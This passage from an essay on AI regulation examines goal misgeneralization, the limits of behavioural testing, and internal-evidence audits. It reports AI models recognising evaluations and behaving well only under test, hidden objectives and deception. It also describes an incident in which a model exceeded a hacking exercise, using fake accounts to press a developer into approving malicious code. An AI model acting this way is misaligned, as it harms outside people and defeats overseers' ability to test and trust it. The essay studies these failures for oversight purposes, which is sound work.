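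A dispatch system built on a frontier model is a harder case, because the law doesn't define "loss of control". A lawyer for a suburban caller's family could argue that the operators lost control once the system stopped following the priorities they had set. The developer could answer that the system never resisted the operators, who could have turned it off. The developer's reading seems more natural, since the terms "evading" control and "circumventing" oversight appear elsewhere in the law.

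SB 53 binds the companies it covers even if they sign nothing, but it requires less explanation than the Code does. An incident report needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened and a few details, such as the date. Developers must publish a model's intended uses, but not how it should choose between conflicting principles.

### Should rules name wrong goals separately?

| Rule | Closest wording to a wrong goal | Treatment of unreliable performance |
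|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" | The same requirements cover both |
| Article 55 | Sources of systemic risk | No explicit robustness requirement |
| Code of Practice | "misalignment with human intent" | A separate propensity |
| SB 53 | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | No separate category |

Naming wrong goals separately can help engineers know what to look for, because a wrong goal can do more harm than a missing skill and needs different tests and repairs.

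However, naming the problem in the Code doesn't ensure that evaluators run the right test. Signatories must make their evaluations scientifically rigorous, and the glossary suggests controlling for spurious correlations and documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A good evaluator could use that advice to look for features that never varied in training. But the Code doesn't specifically require this search, so another evaluator could run standard tests for deception and power-seeking and miss a more ordinary wrong goal.

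Defenders of a single robustness category can point out that robustness is easier to measure, and that a regulator can act on a fall in accuracy without first determining what goal the system has learned. The meaning of "misalignment" is more open to dispute. The Code's glossary doesn't define the term, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can mean a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups may want different things from the same system.

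A single category is also technology-neutral. It applies equally to a language model, a game-playing agent and a skin-lesion classifier, although "goal" is an awkward word for what a classifier learns. Separate categories can overlap, so a company could choose the least embarrassing label. System B, for example, arguably shows misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and a lack of performance reliability.

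The objection that regulators would have to attribute goals to machines is weaker, because testers can report that a system "serves central calls before more urgent suburban ones", and anyone can check this against the system's decisions.

These arguments favour using a single category to decide whether a system has failed, and separate names to decide what to test and repair. Article 15 allows both, if the coming European standard requires providers to report the cause of a failure as well as its size.

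## Is regulating behaviour enough?

Rules about behaviour are mostly enough for ordinary goal misgeneralization, because the harm comes from what a system does. Behaviour in tests is weaker as evidence. Although good tests can show that a dispatch system serves every district properly in the situations tested, no finite set of tests can rule out an unintended goal, especially if the system can recognise a test.

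### The case for behaviour alone

Some safety researchers argue that a system's goal matters only because it predicts what the system will do, so a goal that never affects an action harms nobody. If two dispatch systems would make the same decision in every possible situation, a regulator has no reason to approve one and ban the other, however different their networks are.

They add that nobody can observe an inner goal directly. An investigator can record a network's internal activity, but identifying a goal in it takes a lot of interpretation, and the network may contain nothing that qualifies as one. Behaviour is easier to establish. System B, the ambulance-dispatch system, learned to serve the most urgent central call first. A suburban caller's family could use its logs to show a court that it repeatedly sent crews to less urgent calls in the centre, without having to prove anything about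 the network.

One objection is that a system might behave well only while supervised, so a regulator who looked only at its behaviour would approve it. The same researchers answer that this is also a failure under distribution shift. The conditions change from supervised to unsupervised, and the good behaviour doesn't carry over. Framing the problem this way lets testers study it by experiment, since they can vary the signs of supervision and see how the behaviour changes.

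They concede that trying to be safe and failing differs significantly from not trying. This fits their view better than it may seem to, because the two kinds of system can be expected to behave differently and need different repairs. Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has a reason to ask about a system's goals, to predict what it will do in untested situations.

### What a finite set of tests can establish

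Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical question of whether data can single out one explanation. Here an explanation is a complete policy, covering how the system would act in every possible interaction. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that respond to signs of testing.
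- At least two possible policies agree on everything in the tested set and differ somewhere outside it.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to that set can tell the two policies apart. The proof is short. Suppose the tester supplies inputs o₁, o₂ and so on, and the system responds with actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Leaving aside the signs of testing, which the full proof averages over, the probability of recording a particular interaction h is

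P(h) = ∏ P(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ).

The first factor depends on the tester and the second on the policy π. If two policies agree on every tested interaction, the second factor is the same for both at every step, so both produce any given test record with the same probability. No analysis of the records can then do better than chance at identifying which policy produced them.

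Passing a set of tests shows only that a system's policy is one of those that would pass. Further tests can rule out some of these policies, but they can't narrow them to one while some interactions remain untested, unless something else limits how the system could behave in those interactions.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated 10-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge across the lava. In use, only half the layouts have them. One policy avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes the safe path where there are plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut where there aren't.

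| Failures in 100,000 episodes | Avoids lava everywhere | Takes the shortcut without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Test layouts | 9 | 8 |
| Layouts in use | 24 | 48,381 |

In the tests, the dangerous policy looks very slightly safer. In use, it fails in nearly half the episodes, about as often as the guardrails are missing. The test layouts always include guardrails, just as the coin's position is fixed in CoinRun. Testers would have found the problem at once if they had removed the guardrails from a few layouts.

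Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates that a real language model can behave perfectly in a recognisable test and differently outside it. This shows that such models are possible, but not how common they are.

The theorem depends mainly on its assumption that two such policies exist. If two policies agree on every test, the tests can't separate them. The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce the bad policy, and inductive bias may favour the intended goal. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, says that behavioural tests remain indispensable, and does not claim that a model that passes them is deceiving anyone.

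Still, regulators can't assume that the inductive bias is favourable. Engineers who test a bridge under a few loads can use a well-established theory of steel to predict how it will behave under the loads in between. Nobody has a comparable theory for large neural networks. Brown and Young's successful predictions covered only small agents in simple mazes.

### Failures without concealment

Ordinary goal misgeneralization involves no concealment. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin whether or not anyone is watching, and System B neglects the suburbs even when its operators are watching. These cases therefore don't need the part of the theorem about recognising tests. The rest still applies, because testers see a finite set of situations, and the intended and learned goals can agree in all of them, as they did in CoinRun's original levels.

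Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the result covers systems that depend on some regularity in the tests without any strategy. Within the tests, nobody can tell such a system from one that responds to them strategically. But the two need different remedies, which matters a good deal for regulation.

The right new test can show whether an agent has an ordinary wrong goal. If testers move the coin and the agent still collects it, they can rule out "go right" and look for other proxies, though thinking of those proxies is the main difficulty. But if a system recognises tests, many more tests may rule out nothing, because it can behave well in all those that share some recognisable sign. Testers then have to remove the sign, which they may not have noticed.

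Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the amount of information, in units called nats, that everything the system observes carries about whether it is being tested, where testing and use are equally likely beforehand. Let V be the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between its actions in the two settings. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

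If I is 0.005, V is at most √0.01, or 0.1, so no action can be more than 10 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the observations fully reveal the setting, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula then gives an upper limit of 1.18, which doesn't constrain V because V can't exceed 1.

The formula is useful for ordinary goal misgeneralization too, because the system's observations include the situation itself. Anyone who knows the training levels can see that a level with the coin in the middle isn't one of them. The agent may behave differently there even without registering the difference. If testers drew their levels from the same mix as the levels in use, the agent would miss the coin about as often in testing as in use. For an ambulance service, this supports testing on a large sample of recent calls, presented to the system exactly as live calls are. That would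 give a fair picture of current performance, including the 5 percent of decisions that System B gets wrong in ordinary months, but the sample would not include calls from next year's flood.

### Which claims need more than behaviour?

A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for a smaller claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, sort safety claims by the evidence they need:

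| Claim | Is behavioural evidence sufficient? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or loss of robustness stays within a stated limit | Yes | No |
| The system has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The system has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The system does not deceive | No | Yes |

Their reason for the last two rows is close to Santos-Grueiro's theorem. If a model hides some property throughout an evaluation, its record looks the same as that of a model that never had the property.

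Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance instruments. Seventeen are laws and other frameworks that at least 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019, and the other four are for comparison. For each instrument, they estimated how much access to a model its accepted evidence implies, and compared this with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They call any shortfall in the evaluators' access an "audit gap". Their scale of access runs from behaviour alone, through documentation, to increasingly deep access to the model's internals.

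They discussed seven of the instruments in detail and found none whose claims could all be verified with the available access. Singapore's AI Verify came closest because it breaks principles down into specific tests. They judged that wider access could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but that California's SB 53 would require giving outsiders a kind of access that nobody yet provides at scale.

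Both work at Lexsi Labs, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, so they may have an interest in rules that call for interpretability evidence. Their conclusions are still fairly modest. They say interpretability is too immature to close the gap on its own, and they propose trying it within existing voluntary arrangements before anyone makes it a legal duty.

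Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the law is less convincing than their table of claims. They say governance frameworks require evidence that hidden objectives are absent, but neither Article 55 nor SB 53 mentions hidden objectives. The Code of Practice comes closer, since it names misalignment as a source of risk. They do separate what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify, and they acknowledge that their ratings are partly judgements about what evaluators should be able to obtain. Their review is good evidence that regulators couldn't verify the absence of hidden objectives, but weaker evidence that regulators have asked developers to prove it.

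System B could fall into either half of the table, depending on how the regulator words the requirement. "In every district, the system sends a crew to the most urgent call at least 90 percent of the time" limits performance, and tests can show that System B breaks it. "The system has no unintended priorities" covers the same defect, but no series of tests could show that a system meets it. System B's preference for central calls has gone unnoticed because nobody has looked for it, not because it is hidden in the ordinary sense.

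The word "sufficient" in the table also needs care, because a robustness limit holds only for the conditions testers tried. If the 90 percent requirement did not include the words "in every district", System B would meet it in an ordinary month.

### An outside review of one company's claims

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes claims of the harder kind in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic separately claims that severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, a category closer to goal misgeneralization, has low expected harm. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

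METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed these claims in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

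They accepted a conclusion about harm without accepting that the evidence had settled what the models were disposed to do. A regulator can use this result, but not for long. A new, more capable model removes the main reason for the reassurance, even if nothing is wrong with its goals.

The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They could judge whether the argument was coherent but couldn't rerun the tests. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. By that definition Anthropic's claims were fragile, though they may well be true.

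Giving reviewers more access doesn't automatically help the public. METR's evaluators had a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research and not models' goals. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement of material they can't see.

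An earlier review shows how much behaviour in actual use can affect a risk assessment. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. The reviewers worried that the model's ability to recognise evaluations had weakened the alignment tests, and they knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. They said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Public use also provides behavioural evidence, with the advantage that it isn't staged, but this evidence covers only the conditions that arose in those weeks.

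Access alone may not solve the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing auditing and verification before the science is ready, because companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training improved it or taught it to do well on such tests.

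### When two explanations fit the same behaviour

A recent incident shows why an investigator might want more than a record of what happened. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

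This looks a little like goal misgeneralization. The testers wanted the model to retrieve the data within the simulated network, and it competently pursued the data outside it. Whether the label fits depends on what the training feedback rewarded, which we can't tell from the incident alone. Either way, a rule about behaviour easily covers the incident, because people can object to fake accounts and malicious code without a theory of the model's goals.

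Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict quite different behaviour in ordinary use.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look inside a model in several ways to distinguish between explanations like these. They can use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activity. In activation patching, they copy part of that activity from one run into another and see whether the output changes. They can also compare a model's internals before and after a stage of training to see what changed.

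Seth and Sankarapu describe some encouraging results from linear probes. In realistic scenarios where a model might conceal something, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Other researchers used probes on models that reason at length before answering, and found that an internal signal of refusal could fall sharply partway through the reasoning. Someone who read only the answers would see that the model had complied, but not that it had been on course to refuse.

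In a third study, teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data did considerably better than a team with neither. The result is promising for outside audits, but the comparison does not show how much the tools and the data each contributed.

If a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of honest responses, most of its flags will be false when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe checks a million responses. At the lower detection rate, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive responses but also flag 9,999 honest ones, so only about one flagged response in a hundred would be deceptive. The probe would be useful for choosing which responses to examine, but its flags would be a poor basis for a fine.

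These methods are also aimed mostly at deception. System B doesn't deceive anyone, so even a perfect deception probe would find nothing wrong with it. An investigator could use activation patching to check whether the location of a call drives System B's decisions, but it would be easier to swap the locations in the input, which requires no access to the network. Examining the network's internals therefore adds little when testers have already thought of the proxy.

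Examining a system's internals might add more when testers haven't thought of the proxy. An investigator could search for the internal activity that most influences the system's decisions, then try to work out what it represents. In principle, this could reveal a feature missing from the testers' list. But single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Seth and Sankarapu report that the best-known technique for separating them, the sparse autoencoder, has done worse than plain linear probes on practical tasks.

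Features that never vary in training also cause problems when researchers examine the network's internals. If someone trains a probe to find a representation of the coin in the CoinRun agent, using only the original levels, a probe that detects the end wall would score perfectly, because the coin is always beside it. Finding out which one the probe detects requires showing the agent a level where the coin and the wall are apart. An ordinary behavioural test would need the same level, but with a probe nobody has to specify the right move or let the agent act. That could matter a lot if the action is dangerous or the right move is unknown.

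Santos-Grueiro shows how such evidence could in theory get around the theorem. Two policies that produce the same actions in every test may still differ in their internal activity, and an investigator who records that activity can then tell them apart. But different internal activity doesn't necessarily mean different goals, since networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that access to internals solves verification in general, or that current tools can give strong guarantees.

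Even so, internal evidence could help with the dispute over the newer Claude models. If investigators found that a model represented a situation as a test, and that suppressing this representation made its behaviour worse, recognition of the test would be a much more likely explanation than improved training. If the behaviour stayed the same, the case for improved training would be stronger, though not conclusive, since the investigators might have suppressed the wrong representation.

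### Four kinds of rule

Regulators have at least four options, and they would affect System B differently.

| Rule | What it might require for System B | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A duty about outcomes | Correct decisions in at least 90% of cases in every district | The provider measures an average, or never tests the relevant calls |
| Limits on the conditions of use | Human dispatchers take over when calls no longer resemble the tested ones | Nobody included the location of urgent calls in the comparison |
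| Caution when uncertain | The system asks a dispatcher when it is unsure | The system is confident about the wrong call |
| Access to internals | Investigators examine what drives the ranking of calls | They can't interpret what they find, or can't publish it |

Outcome duties, which already make up most of Article 15, are the natural starting point because they apply whatever caused the failure. Their weakness is that, without the right tests, a breach may come to light only when someone dies.

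Limits on use follow quite directly from the theorem, because if evidence covers only the tested situations, permission can be limited to them. The UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access as standard in its hacking tests at the time of the incident but, as Anthropic notes, no longer does. That limit protects outsiders whatever goal a model has learned. A limit on a dispatch system is harder to write, because emergencies are varied and a system that hands over to people at every unusual event would be of little use. The regulator also has to know which differences matter. For example, a limit on use during floods would not stop System B from neglecting the suburbs for the rest of the year.

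Rules that require caution have some experimental support. Researchers told language-model agents that they could quit a task and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. The agents' average safety score rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Researchers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, a learning agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help, and that it can do so while asking less and less often.

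These results depend on the agent, or some monitor, noticing that something is unusual or risky. In CoinRun the agent usually asked for help only after it had passed the coin. A much simpler rule, asking for help when a level is taking a long time, did better than sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations. A dispatch service could copy this by alerting a person whenever an urgent call has waited more than, say, ten minutes. That rule would catch System B without using its confidence or its goal. It would need an independent judgement of urgency, perhaps from the person who answers the phone.

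Caution also offers little protection against a system that conceals its aims, because such a system could choose not to ask. Researchers who favour this approach accept that limit and intend the approach mainly as part of training, not as a way to catch a misaligned system after release.

Access to a model's internals is the most demanding option, and for most high-risk systems it would be a poor use of a regulator's time because changing the test inputs takes less work. Access is easier to justify when a developer claims that a powerful model has no dangerous hidden objective, since tests alone cannot support that claim. A regulator could then ask for evidence from inside the model, or ask the developer to replace the claim with one that tests can support.
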